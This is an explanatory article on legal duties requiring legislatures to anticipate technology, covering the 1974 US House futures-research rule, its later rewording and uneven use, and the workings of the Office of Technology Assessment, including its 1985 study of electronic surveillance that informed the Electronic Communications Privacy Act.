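# Legislative duties to anticipate future technologies, and why they often go unmet

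## What is a legal duty to anticipate technology?

A legal duty to anticipate technology is a requirement, in a statute or in a legislature's own rules, to study technical developments before their effects arrive, so that lawmakers can act on the findings. "Foresight duty" and "foresight mandate" are shorter names for it. The duty may fall on people inside or outside the legislature, and the provision that creates it may be only a few words long or may set up an entire agency.

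Such duties vary in how much they require, as two American examples from the 1970s show. In 1974 the House of Representatives adopted a rule that requires most of its standing committees (the permanent ones, each with its own subject area) to keep "future research and forecasting" in their fields under study. *Foresight*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter piece on Congress, quotes the rule. The U.S. Congress's *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* went much further by creating an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose basic function was to give Congress "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of technology.

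### Forecast, foresight and technology assessment

Take driverless trucks, and an imaginary transport committee that must decide whether to legislate on them.

A forecast states what will happen by when, ideally with a probability. For example, a forecast might give a 60 per cent chance that driverless trucks will carry a tenth of long-distance freight by the end of 2032. Anybody with the freight statistics could then score it in 2033.

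Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures. The committee's staff might pick two important uncertainties, such as how fast the trucks get cheaper and whether the states agree on one set of road rules. Combining two outcomes for each gives four futures, and the staff then look at how the draft bill would hold up in each, without having to say which is most likely. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) describes this method for British civil servants and calls it a scenario matrix. Its example combines whether Britain leads or follows in innovation with whether nations are open or closed.

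Technology assessment starts from the decision lawmakers face. An assessment of self-driving trucks would examine their effects on drivers' pay, road deaths and towns that depend on truck stops, and how those effects would change if Congress licensed the trucks itself or left the matter to the states. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut congressman who led the push for technology assessment in the 1960s, wrote in 1967 that it "is not technological forecasting or program planning". In his account, it makes predictions only to show the consequences of a programme. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, includes his definition.

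Of these products, only a forecast can be marked right or wrong, but the OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, a guide for governments, gives the usual reasons for a legislature not to ask for forecasts alone. Forecasts tend to be right in ordinary times and to fail at the big shifts, when a government most needs them. A range of likelihoods helps less than hoped, because readers take the middle of the range for the real future. And a question narrow enough to score, such as whether a given country will suffer a violent coup within two years, may be too narrow to guide a policy. These are fair points, but scenarios cannot turn out wrong, so a body that owes only scenarios could produce them for decades without anybody learning whether it is good at its job.

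Laws seldom distinguish forecasting from technology assessment. The Congressional Research Service finds no single authoritative definition of technology assessment. A 1971 study by its predecessor, the Legislative Reference Service, counted forecasting as part of assessment, although Daddario had separated the two four years earlier. The House rule uses the word "forecasting" but does not require dated predictions that anyone could check.

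Some people doubted that assessment was possible at all. At a 1970 hearing, an academic told Daddario's subcommittee that it was "conceptually impossible" because societies are too interconnected for any committee to trace a technology's direct and indirect effects, even in hindsight. The academic added that the market had on the whole guided technology well. The impossibility argument is strongest against a promise to trace every effect, and the 1971 study came close to making one when it called for catastrophic consequences to be foreseen and avoided before a technology became entrenched. Daddario was more modest, emphasizing short-term effects that natural science could measure and analysts could predict with useful probability, and mostly setting aside slow changes in values. That makes the duty feasible, but it leaves out many long-term effects.

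### Why Congress wanted its own early warning

In Congress, the wish for such a duty grew out of a complaint about the executive branch, which both proposed the big scientific programmes and employed the people who understood them. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith because they lacked the executive's facilities. Senator Edward Bartlett, who introduced a bill that year for a congressional science office, objected that committees too often got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), Daddario's subcommittee then argued for an early warning system, his bill of March 1967 for a technology assessment board failed, the subcommittee commissioned four studies, and more hearings in 1969 and 1970 led to the Act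 of 1972. During the House debate that year, Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Peter Blair, author of a book on OTA, reports that many people saw the office as part of a reassertion of Congress against Richard Nixon. That can be only part of the explanation, since Miller and Bartlett were complaining more than five years before Nixon took office. Some members thought the existing support agencies could do the work for less. Much of the complaint in the speeches concerned whose experts Congress had to rely on, and little of it concerned the distant future. A legislature with that grievance may be satisfied once it has its own experts, even if they don't look far ahead.

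### Who owes the duty, and in what form

A foresight duty can fall on a committee, an office of the legislature, the executive, or a future legislature. The duty tends to take a different legal form for each.

A committee's duty to anticipate technology usually comes from a chamber rule. The US Constitution lets each chamber determine its own rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Affecting Committees* (2005) describes committees as agents of the House that must comply with the rules that apply to them. The House adopts its rules at the start of every two-year Congress, but in practice it carries over most of the old text. On January 3, 2025, it readopted the previous rules with specific amendments, "as is customary", according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress*. A duty in the rules can therefore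 survive for decades without anybody defending it. The House can also delete the duty quickly, without the Senate or the president, and the duty binds only the House while it stands.

An office of the legislature normally needs an authorizing statute, a law that creates a body or programme and sets out what it must do. One example is the US Technology Assessment Act of 1972. Its opening findings include that Congress's existing mechanisms were not designed to supply independent information on the effects of technology. The Act then creates the Office of Technology Assessment, lists its tasks and sets out who may request a study. Near the end, it adds a second, smaller foresight duty, requiring the office to submit a report by March 15 each year that identifies, as far as feasible, the areas of technology that need future analysis.

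For the executive branch, the duty usually takes the form of a mandated report, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* defines as a report that a statute requires a federal agency to submit to Congress or its committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), a typical clause specifies the report's contents, the official responsible, the recipient, the deadline, and whether the report is due once or repeatedly. A clause in a statute is binding. Congress also requests reports in the committee reports that accompany bills, but these requests lack the force of law unless the statute incorporates them by reference. Agencies may still comply to stay on good terms with the committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?*

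A future legislature can also owe a duty under a review clause, which requires a law to be re-examined by a set date or at set intervals. American sunset provisions are stronger, because the authority itself expires unless Congress renews it. Even expiry may not prompt a review, since Congress has at times kept funding programmes whose funding authorizations had lapsed, and that funding was legally valid, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*.

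A statute binds the executive more tightly than a chamber rule does, but the difference is smaller for Congress itself. An agency must obey a statute until another statute changes it, which takes both chambers and either the president's signature or the votes to override a veto. Congress has more freedom. Saturno gives the example of the law that set up the Department of Energy, which made the department's appropriations subject to annual authorization. If Congress skips the authorization and appropriates the money anyway, the appropriation is just as valid. He describes such provisions as directives that Congress gives itself and is free to follow or alter. Leaving the courts aside, then, a duty that legislators place on themselves lasts only as long as they choose to keep it, whether it is in a statute or a chamber rule.

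### A duty without money

Congress funds much of the government in two steps. It first passes an authorizing statute, then an appropriation, a separate law that supplies the money and usually covers one year. The Constitution requires only the appropriation. The separation comes from the chambers' own rules, which date from 1837 in the House and 1850 in the Senate. It was meant to reduce delay, because members had complained in 1835 that arguments over new laws were holding up the spending bills.

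A sum in an authorizing statute is therefore more like an upper limit than a commitment. Congress may appropriate less or nothing, even where the law authorizes "not less than" a stated amount. The 1972 Act authorized up to $5 million for OTA over its first two fiscal years. The first appropriation, which the Congressional Research Service dates to fiscal year 1974, was $2 million. The Act gave the office its powers only "within the limits of available appropriations".

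An agency's statutory duties remain in force when Congress stops funding them. Saturno, following the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), notes that a failure to appropriate money does not by itself repeal those duties by implication, a principle with roots in an 1886 Supreme Court case. Without legal permission, the agency also may not cover the gap with funds meant for another purpose, so it is left with a duty it cannot afford to perform. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) has been in that position since 1995, when Congress defunded it but left its statute on the books.

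Such a body can be revived. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that studies how other agencies work, also lost its funding in 1995, but Congress restored it in 2009 with a $1.5 million appropriation.

### Four tests of compliance

Whether anybody has met a foresight duty is really four questions. Did the responsible people set up the body that the law called for? Did it deliver the product? Did the product arrive on time? Did anyone use it in a decision? Suppose that Congress had passed this clause in 2026:

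*The Secretary of Transportation shall establish a Panel on Driverless Freight and, not later than March 1, 2028, and every two years thereafter, submit to the transport committees of both chambers a report on the probable effects of driverless trucks over the following ten years, with options for legislation.*

An invented history of the first four reports might run like this.

| Report due | What happens | Set up? | Delivered? | On time? | Used? |
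|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | The panel meets, but its report arrives in May 2029, after the House committee has finished its trucking bill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| March 2030 | The panel reissues the old report with new dates; one senator quotes it at a hearing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| March 2032 | The members' terms have lapsed, so the department's ordinary staff write a short paper, and a committee builds its licensing bill on it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
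| March 2034 | Congress has denied funds for the work, and nothing arrives | No | No | No | No |

With the 2028 report, the duty clearly passes one test and fails another. Someone reading the department's list of publications would count the report as a success, but a committee member would remember that it came too late to matter. In 2032 the department breaks the clause's first requirement but does more for Congress than in either earlier round, so failing a lower test does not rule out passing a higher one. The clause's wording is the same in 2034 as in 2026.

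None of this measures whether the panel was right about trucks. Unlike scenarios, a dated forecast in the 2028 report would let somebody check in 2038.

The tests also differ in how hard they are to apply. Appointments and delivery dates are recorded, but whether a committee has used a report is a matter of judgement. It can cite a report that changed nobody's mind, or be influenced by one it never mentions, and a report may be as much a reason for leaving the law alone as for a new bill. Statutes give little help in judging use. The 1972 Act commits Congress to using the information it gathers, but only "whenever appropriate, as one factor" in its work on pending matters, and it is hard to think of any conduct by a committee that would clearly fall short of that.

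## What did US House committees do with their 1974 duty to study the future?

For about a decade, some House committees did part of what the 1974 rule requires. They held hearings on the future of water, small business and old age, and in the early 1980s one committee published two reports on foresight. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service helped the committees. There is little evidence of committee work under the rule after the mid-1980s, although it still applies to 19 of the 20 standing committees.

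### The wording, the date and the exemptions

The House adopted the Committee Reform Amendments on October 8, 1974, and the new committee duties took effect on January 3, 1975, according to notes in the House Manual, the House's annotated edition of its rules (*Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, 104th Congress, 1995 to 1997). Other accounts differ on the year. First Branch Forecast gives 1975, while the Wilson Center's *Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future*, a history of a members' group that promoted the duty, gives 1974 in one place and 1976 in another. The 1976 date may come from confusing the provision with the group's founding that year.

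The provision came at the end of a long sentence about oversight, or checking how agencies carry out the laws. Each committee had to "undertake futures research and forecasting" about the subjects assigned to it, and to do so "on a continuing basis". William J. Lanouette quoted the same operative words in *Congress Takes a Peek Into Its Crystal Balls*, a July 1978 *National Journal* report, so the text in the 1990s edition is probably the text as adopted. "Futures research" was then the field's name for roughly what governments now call foresight.

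The paragraph containing the futures research duty also orders committees to review how existing laws are working, a duty the House took over from a 1970 statute. Committees must also look for conditions that might call for new laws, whether or not anybody has introduced a bill. The House added this search and the futures research duty in 1974, in the same sentence. The drafters probably wanted committees to look ahead so they could see what legislation Congress would need.

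At first the rule exempted two committees, Appropriations and Budget. The exemption covered both forecasting and the review of existing laws, so it doesn't show that the House thought these committees didn't need forecasts. The current *Rules of the House of Representatives* exempts only Appropriations. The Ethics Committee therefore has the same duty to research the future of its subject as the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The duty covers artificial intelligence wherever it falls within a committee's jurisdiction.

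The 1974 reform that created the duty also raised each House committee's entitlement from six professional staff to eighteen, and from six clerical staff to twelve, according to *Congressional Information Processes for Coordinating National Policies* (Beckman and Stevens, 1975). The paper describes conditions on the party balance of the new posts, with a third going to the minority's choices, but none related to forecasting. Committees thus gained people who could have done the work, but no money or posts reserved for it.

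### A rewording in 1999

The current wording comes from a general tidying of the House rules in January 1999. *Recodifying the standing Rules of the House of Representatives* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1999), a draft that prints the old and new text side by side, cut the number of rules from 52 to 28. The stated intent was to make "no substantive change", but the wording of the foresight provision changed in three ways.

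The most important change is the verb. Committees used to have to "undertake" futures research and forecasting. Now each must "review and study on a continuing basis" four subjects, the last of which is "future research and forecasting on subjects within its jurisdiction". Under the old wording, the imaginary transport committee deciding about driverless trucks would have had to produce a forecast or get somebody else to produce one. Now it could comply by reading a forecast from the Department of Transportation. If nobody had made a forecast, it is not obvious that the committee would have to do anything.

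The 1999 text also changed the stated purpose. Previously, the words about deciding whether to continue, curtail or eliminate a programme applied only to the review of existing laws, but the new version puts them at the head of the whole list. Read literally, committees now study forecasts in order to judge existing programmes, a narrower reason for looking ahead than the 1974 text gave.

The third change drops a single letter. The 104th Congress's Manual and Lanouette's quotation from 1978 both have "futures research", the name of a field, but the 1999 draft has "future research" in both its old and new columns, which could mean research not yet done. This looks like a copying error.

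The drafters said they meant to change nothing, which is a good argument that the older, stronger duty still applies, and that is probably the right reading. But since 1999, a chair who wanted to do little has been able to rely on the weaker wording.

### The analysts and the Clearinghouse

Two groups formed outside the committees to help them. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) set up the Futures Research Group in 1975. Its five analysts paired futurists with specialists in a field rather than trying to be experts on every subject themselves. They also worked with committee staff on witness lists, questions and background papers for what people on Capitol Hill called foresight hearings. The *CRS Annual Report 1976* lists futures research among the agency's special research services, next to ocean research.

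By the summer of 1978, more than half of all congressional offices had sent the group requests. William Renfro, one of its analysts, told Lanouette that the job had gone from selling members on futures research to "trying to keep up with the backlog of requests". The group hoped that by autumn its computer system, the Futures Information Retrieval SysTem (FIRST), would be running and giving members and staff access to several thousand forecasts. One member of the group worried about a "deluge" of outside requests, because lobbyists and consultants would also want to use the system.

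That is a lot of interest, but it came from offices in general, while the rule applied to committees. A member wanting material for a speech about the year 2000 would count in the same total as a committee preparing to legislate. The figures also come from people whose jobs depended on the demand.

Representative Charles Rose, a North Carolina Democrat, and several colleagues founded the second group, the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, in the spring of 1976. It was a members' caucus with its own staff, and one of its stated goals was to help committee members carry out the House rule. By mid-1978 it had 66 representatives and four senators as members and four full-time staff, and at its height it claimed more than 100 members from both chambers. Anne Cheatham, who ran it, described its job as putting people who make forecasts in touch with people who could use them, and it did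 no forecasting itself.

The Clearinghouse published a monthly newsletter called *What's Next?* and kept a list of people around the country willing to look at bills from a long-term point of view. Its staff also ran a programme to scan more than 70 periodicals for trends. Its best-known activity was a monthly dinner at which 30 or so members talked off the record with a guest. Guests included Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock*, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. In June 1978 Alice Rivlin, who directed the Congressional Budget Office, summed up for the members what 16 earlier speakers had predicted. When she finished by asking what they should do, the bells rang for a vote on an appropriations bill, and some members joked "Spend! Spend!" and left to vote.

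Dinners like these may well have changed how individual members thought. One participant told Lanouette that being just a year ahead of constituents on some issues was a real help, though the guests had a much longer horizon in mind. Attendance was voluntary, so the members who came were presumably those who needed the least persuading.

The Clearinghouse closed more because of House rules on caucuses than because of any judgement about its work. According to the Wilson Center, it dissolved in January 1994 after new rules required such groups to cut personnel costs, refuse private donations and government grants, and disclose their finances. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Reflections on Federal Foresight Initiatives in the 1970s* (2016), a recollection by a former member of the Comptroller General's staff, instead links the closure to the Republican takeover of Congress,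 which came a year later. The Wilson Center's account is more specific and, if correct, means the Clearinghouse closed while Democrats still ran the House. A private companion body, the Congressional Institute for the Future, was funded mostly by foundation grants and continued until 1999.

### Hearings and one impact forecast

Lanouette lists foresight hearings held by mid-1978 on the future of small business, problems that ageing people would face, economic change, water resources, science and technology, and secondary school enrolment up to the end of the century. Hearings on renewable resources, water reuse and human resources were to follow. He does not name the committees, so some of the hearings may have been in the Senate, where the House rule did not apply.

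A hearing is a weak kind of futures research, because a committee can question witnesses without ever reaching a conclusion of its own. Still, the list shows that within four years of the rule taking effect, committees had spent time on long-range subjects and used the Futures Research Group to prepare. The school hearing came closer to a true forecast than the others could, because most of the pupils who would attend secondary school in the next decade had already been born.

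The group also wrote what Lanouette calls the first "impact forecast", in 1977. It went into the committee report on S. 1363, a bill to encourage factories to generate electricity together with their industrial steam. Of the futures work of those years, this was the most closely tied to a particular bill. But S. 1363 was a Senate bill, so the committee that published the forecast may well have been a Senate committee, which had no duty to publish one.

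Lanouette reports that a few committee chairmen wanted the Congressional Research Service to limit its reports on emerging issues to topics they considered important, and that others kept the reports from their colleagues. This makes the record harder to interpret, because a committee could comply with the words of the rule by having a good report on file while most of its members did not know it existed. Cheatham said that executive branch witnesses were afraid to tell Congress honestly what they expected, because Congress might order them to fix it.

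### The request of September 1980

The best single piece of evidence is a September 1980 request, described in the Clearinghouse's history, for House committees to set out the big issues they expected in the 1980s. The plan was to give members one comprehensive catalogue of the issues Congress expected. Collecting and compiling the committees' views took more than two years.

So the catalogue of the 1980s was not ready until late 1982 at the earliest, more than a quarter of the way through the decade. On February 1, 1983, a *Nashville Banner* editorial described the replies. The Congress that received the request had ended in January 1981, and the next in January 1983.

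The delay matters because the rule requires work "on a continuing basis". A committee that had studied its subject continuously since 1975 would have had most of an answer in its files and could have sent it within weeks. The two-year delay suggests that most committees had to start from nothing.

The list may have been slow to appear for other reasons. The Wilson Center says that it drew on reports by 200 subcommittees, and a caucus with a few employees would have needed a long time to sort so many replies. An election came two months after the request, and some subcommittees would have had new chairmen by the time they replied. The history doesn't separate the time that committees took to reply from the time that the compilers needed, or identify the committees that replied promptly. The episode is good evidence that the House as a whole had no current picture of the future to hand over,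 but weaker evidence about any one committee.

The content of the replies is also revealing. The surviving sample covers a wide range:

- the decline of car and steel manufacturing, and the effects of automation on it
- the loss of farmland and groundwater
- the cost of medical care and of supporting old people
- the patenting of life forms, and access to life-saving technologies
- new communications technologies, with their effects on privacy, on jobs and on national consensus

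Some of the replies have aged well. One, written around 1981, linked the growth of video to a fragmenting national consensus, a worry that became much more common later. But none of the replies in the sample gives a date or a probability, so nobody could have checked in 1990 how well a committee had done. Most state only that a subject "demands attention" or "must be analyzed". The reply on roads, railways and water pipes raises the question of whether use will decline or decentralization will require yet more investment. That could have led to a useful pair of scenarios, but the sample contains none. Many of the items, such as medical costs and the troubles of the steel industry, were already familiar problems in 1980.

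The Clearinghouse used the replies to draw up a shorter list of issues for 1984. It put a national water policy first, followed by trade, biotechnology, the merging of computer and telecommunications systems, population shifts, farmland and new forms of health care. Six years earlier, a participant in the monthly dinners had predicted that water policy would soon become a popular issue. He may have been right, or the same group of people may have kept raising it.

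### The Energy and Commerce reports

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce did much more than answer a questionnaire. It published *Congressional Foresight* (1982), a 140-page volume that the Congressional Research Service prepared for the committee. The volume is dated December 1982 but came out in 1983. It was the third of four reports in a project to identify national issues likely to become critical, and to need legislation, within 6 to 50 years. According to its subtitle, it covers the history of congressional foresight, recent experiences with it, and implementation strategies. It collects several studies, and 25 of its pages reprint articles about foresight in Congress.

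The committee followed it with the Foresight Task Force's *Foresight in the private sector* (1983), which has the subtitle "how can government use it?"

A horizon of 6 to 50 years is long for any legislature, and a project of four reports seems to satisfy the verb "undertake", even if the committee had the Congressional Research Service write them. The subjects of the two volumes also show that, eight years after the House adopted the rule, people in Congress were still working on strategies for implementing foresight and were looking to private companies for ideas.

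Evidence of committee foresight is scarce after the mid-1980s. First Branch Forecast regretted in 2020 that the legislative examples in a National Academy of Public Administration collection on foresight date from 1974 to 1985, while the executive ones are much more recent. The Academy's recollection of the 1970s puts the turning point earlier, in the spring of 1981, when the Reagan administration abolished planning staffs in the civilian departments. That decision did not affect the House rule or the Clearinghouse, but it removed many of the government forecasters whose work a committee could have used.

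### Bills that would have gone further

Supporters of the rule tried several times to strengthen the duty. The first attempt was the "sunrise" bill of 1978, H.R. 10421, sponsored by Representative Butler Derrick, a South Carolina Democrat. It would have required committees to include an impact forecast in all legislation they sent to the floor, not only in the accompanying reports. The bill did not pass. Its name played on "sunset" provisions, which Senator Edmund Muskie was proposing to add to all legislation at about the same time. His proposal died in committee.

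Requiring a forecast in every bill would have dealt with the main weakness of the 1974 rule, which is that nobody can tell when a committee has broken it. Any member could have checked whether the forecast was there. But Congress was already piling up requirements of this type. The House had begun to demand inflation impact statements and the Senate regulatory ones, and both chambers wanted arms control impact statements. Senators had proposed further statements on the family, free enterprise, the deficit, consumers and paperwork, and the Chief Justice had asked for one on the workload of the courts. With so many to write, staff would have been tempted to fill in a standard paragraph, and the forecasts might have been worthless.

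By the summer of 1983 the Clearinghouse had produced three more proposals, through a forum called the Global Foresight Roundtable. None of them passed.

| Proposal | Who would have looked ahead | What they would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Trends Assessment Act (H.R. 3070) | A new Office of Critical Trends Analysis in the executive branch, with $5 million a year | Report every four years on economic, technological, demographic, political and environmental trends over 20 years |
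| Global Resources, Environment and Population Act (S. 1025 and H.R. 2491) | An interagency council | Report every year on population trends and on whether resources would meet future needs |
| "Cost-Conscious Congress" resolution (H.J. Res. 248) | The executive branch as a whole | Conform to the recommendations of the Global 2000 Report |

The Critical Trends Assessment Act was the most carefully designed of the three. It would have given an office a fixed budget and required it to report to both chambers every four years on trends over the next 20 years. Each report would have covered how existing policies and alternatives to them would affect each trend. An advisory council would have encouraged public discussion of alternative futures. The four-year interval was sensible for trends of that length and would have allowed each report to check the previous one, although the summary of the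 bill mentions no such check.

The resolution on the Global 2000 Report was the least likely to succeed. The Carter administration spent three years on the report, which covered world population, resources and the environment, and published it in July 1980, during an election campaign. The Reagan administration rejected it. A joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, so the sponsors were asking Reagan to bind himself to a report his administration had rejected.

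All three proposals would have placed the work in the executive branch. In the 1960s, members who wanted technology assessment had complained that Congress depended too much on the executive for expertise. By 1983, the strongest supporters of foresight in Congress were drafting laws that would have increased that dependence. A plausible reason is that they had spent seven years trying to get committees to do the work and had seen the results, though no statement by a sponsor confirms this.

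### Nowhere to report the work

Committees have to account for themselves in two documents, and the rules have not required either of them to deal with forecasting.

The first is the activity report. The Congressional Research Service's *Guide to Committee Activity Reports* (2018) describes these reports as a public record of what committees do, which often includes information not available elsewhere and varies with each committee's structure and habits. Under the rules of the 104th Congress, every House committee had to report, by January 2 of each odd-numbered year, on its activities under the rules that govern committees. The foresight provision is in one of those rules, so a committee that had done futures research ought to have reported it. But the required sections covered legislation and oversight plans, with a summary of any further oversight, so a committee with nothing to say about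 the future could omit the subject without leaving a section blank.

The second document is the oversight plan, which the House introduced in 1995. Committees had to adopt one by February 15 in the first year of each Congress. The plan had to show coordination with other committees, give priority to programmes with permanent funding or authority, and aim to review every significant law at least once every ten years. For four years, the House enforced the requirement by refusing to consider a resolution to fund a committee's expenses until the committee had filed its plan. The House repealed that penalty in 1999, in the same resolution that reworded the foresight provision.

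The House has rewritten the section on plans three times since 2017, and in 2021 it also told committee chairs to give priority to issues of inequity. Plans must now list programmes whose authorizations have lapsed, describe those the committee intends to reauthorize, and recommend moving some spending into annual appropriations. A committee may add "other oversight activities" if it considers them necessary, and these could include forecasting.

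The activity reports would support a better test of compliance than any memoir or magazine article. About twenty committees, each reporting once per Congress, should have produced roughly 500 reports from 1975 to 2022. A researcher could search them for "forecasting", "foresight" and "futures research", count those that describe actual work, and check whether the number fell after 1985. The count would miss some relevant work, since a committee might hold a hearing on water supplies without calling it futures research. Without such a count, the evidence of widespread neglect is mostly the 1980 request and testimony from people who knew the subject well but wanted Congress to do more, and so had an interest in describing the shortfall.

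### The four tests

The rule requires a committee with more than 20 members to create an oversight subcommittee, or to order its existing subcommittees to do oversight, to help it meet its duties under the clause, which include forecasting. But a committee can comply with a subcommittee that only reviews how agencies spend money and never looks ahead. The Futures Research Group and the Clearinghouse were better suited to forecasting, but the rule required neither, so no committee was in breach when the Clearinghouse closed.

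It is hard to judge whether committees met the duty because the provision does not say what they must produce. If one hearing on a long-range subject is enough, several committees probably complied in the late 1970s. If the duty requires research that ends in a written finding, there is a strong case that Energy and Commerce complied in the early 1980s, and a modest one for the subcommittees that answered the 1980 request. A committee that did nothing for a whole Congress would have failed either standard, though since 1999 reading other people's forecasts may have been enough to comply.

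The 1974 duty applied "on a continuing basis," which set no deadline, so committees could not be late in meeting it. The 1980 request came closest to setting one, and the House as a whole did not respond within any reasonable time.

The industrial steam bill shows that a forecast could get as far as a committee report, but it doesn't show that any member voted differently because of it. One participant in the Clearinghouse told Lanouette that looking at alternative futures might convince members that a problem had no legislative solution, which he would have counted as a great achievement. That kind of success would be hard to observe because it would produce no law. The cases where chairmen kept reports from their colleagues are easier to classify, since members can't use work they have never seen.

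## How did the Office of Technology Assessment work?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote studies for congressional committees from January 1974 until September 1995. It worked under the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which was far more specific than the 1974 House rule that told committees to study the future. That rule did not specify who would do the work or what they should produce. A major OTA study usually took one to two years and ended with a set of policy options but no recommendation. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether OTA could start a study and whether it could release the results.

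### The duties in the Act

Congress declared in the Act that it was essential to anticipate and understand the consequences of technology, and to consider them in setting policy. Besides its "early indications", the office had to develop "other coordinate information which may assist the Congress". The U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, lists the eight duties that came with this function. In plainer words, OTA had to:

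1. identify the existing or probable impacts of technology
2. work out cause and effect, where possible
3. find other technical methods of carrying out a given programme
4. find other programmes that would reach the same goal
5. estimate and compare the impacts of these alternatives
6. present its findings to the appropriate committees
7. point out where its assessments needed more research or data
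8. do related work at the direction of those entitled to request assessments

Congress did not ask the office to recommend anything. It also set no time horizon, so "early" could mean six months or twenty years before a technology spread. The first duty covered both existing and probable impacts, so OTA could comply by studying a technology that millions of people already used.

### From request to release

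Only the chair of any congressional committee, OTA's board or its director could request an assessment. A chair could do so alone or on behalf of the ranking minority member (the committee's senior member from the other party) or a majority of the committee's members. The director had to consult the board first. An ordinary member of Congress had to persuade one of these people.

In practice, a committee's chair and ranking member usually requested assessments together, often with the support of a second committee, according to *The Assessment Process*, the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) description of its own methods. Informal talks between the office and committee members and staff came before the formal request, according to a chart in *The OTA Legacy*, a CD-ROM archive of OTA's publications. Once a request arrived, OTA staff checked whether they had the people for it, whether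 they could usefully answer the question, and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which made the final decision.

The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove him sooner. The director sat on the board but had no vote. The other twelve members were split equally between the two parties in each chamber, so neither party could outvote the other, even when it controlled Congress. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate.

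For each major study, the staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. The panel met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticized drafts. Nobody tried to make its members agree, and OTA alone was responsible for the text. The National Academies, the other main source of scientific advice to Congress, by contrast generally bring experts together to write a consensus recommendation.

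While the panel advised, the staff collected data, ran surveys and workshops, visited sites, and hired contractors for specific analyses. They sent a draft to reviewers inside and outside the office, revised it, and passed it to the director and then to the board, which had to authorize its release. The committees that had requested the study received the full report, and every member of Congress received a summary. The public got access last, and the board could withhold material for security reasons or under Freedom of Information Act exemptions.

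The Congressional Research Service cites Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to explain the preference for options. Peha wrote in 2006 that many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do, and would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices, with the pros and cons of each. Options also helped the office keep the trust of both parties. The drawback is that members can pick the option they favoured before they opened the report.

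### Staff, money and output

OTA had 42 staff in fiscal year 1974 and 151 in 1977. Congress then capped staff at 130 from fiscal 1978 and at 143 from 1985. Budget documents from the early 1990s nevertheless show about 200 people, possibly because the office had begun to count contractors. About two-thirds of the staff were researchers, of whom 58 per cent had PhDs and about 40 per cent were temporary, recruited for a particular assessment.

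The office's budget grew from an initial $2 million to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked in 1992 at about $35 million in 2019 dollars.

The office published nearly 750 documents over its lifetime, but this total includes background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired the board in 1995, said in a farewell statement that once the office was well under way, each year it started about 20 projects, had 30 to 60 in progress, and published up to 55 reports. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) reprints his statement.

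Dividing the 1995 budget by 20 new projects gives a rough cost of $1 million each, including overheads, briefings and testimony. A typical study probably cost somewhat less, because the budget also covered smaller jobs.

Houghton's numbers can also be used to estimate how long projects took. If 20 started each year and 30 to 60 were in progress at any time, the average project lasted one and a half to three years. That is longer than the one to two years that OTA gave for its comprehensive assessments, but the numbers are round and the projects in progress may have included follow-up work.

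### A worked example: electronic surveillance

In the mid-1980s OTA studied government use of computers at the request of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs and the House Judiciary subcommittee on civil liberties, which Representative Robert Kastenmeier chaired. It divided the work into several volumes. *Federal Government Information Technology: Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) covered surveillance, and another volume covered computer modelling and the government's own foresight.

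Five project staff worked on the volume, with Priscilla Regan as principal author. The assessment's advisory panel had 20 members, including professors, company executives, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the director of Atlanta's public library. At a workshop in May 1985, officials from the FBI, the Customs Service and the Justice Department met defence lawyers, academics and another ACLU representative. Justice Department officials also reviewed the draft.

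OTA also surveyed federal agencies, leaving out the CIA and two military intelligence agencies to keep the study unclassified. Of the 142 agency components that replied, 35 used or planned to use electronic surveillance technology, six of them to monitor or intercept e-mail. Agencies also reported 85 computerized record systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, with about 288 million records on 114 million people. None of the operators supplied the accuracy statistics OTA requested. Members of Congress had complained in the 1960s that they could not get this kind of information themselves, and the 1972 Act required agencies to give it to OTA on request.

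Regan and her colleagues then compared the technology with the law. The federal wiretap statute of 1968 protected only communications that an eavesdropper could hear, so it did not cover data passing between computers. The team identified five places where somebody could intercept an e-mail: the sender's machine, the network, the recipient's mailbox, the printer (some services delivered messages on paper) and the e-mail company's files. They found little or no legal protection at most of these points.

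Regan and her colleagues gave Congress three options for e-mail. It could protect messages at every stage as it protected first-class letters, protect some stages more than others, or do nothing for now. In the text, which was less neutral than the list, they warned of the costs of waiting and wrote that "the time appears ripe for policy guidance". On telephone calls, they argued that a single clear policy "would disadvantage no one", though police officers who suddenly needed warrants might have disagreed.

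Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in October 1986. The act extended the wiretap law to electronic communications and added rules on stored messages and on devices that record the numbers a person dials. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), quotes OTA's findings that legal protection for e-mail was "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent" and that e-mail remained open to unauthorized surveillance.

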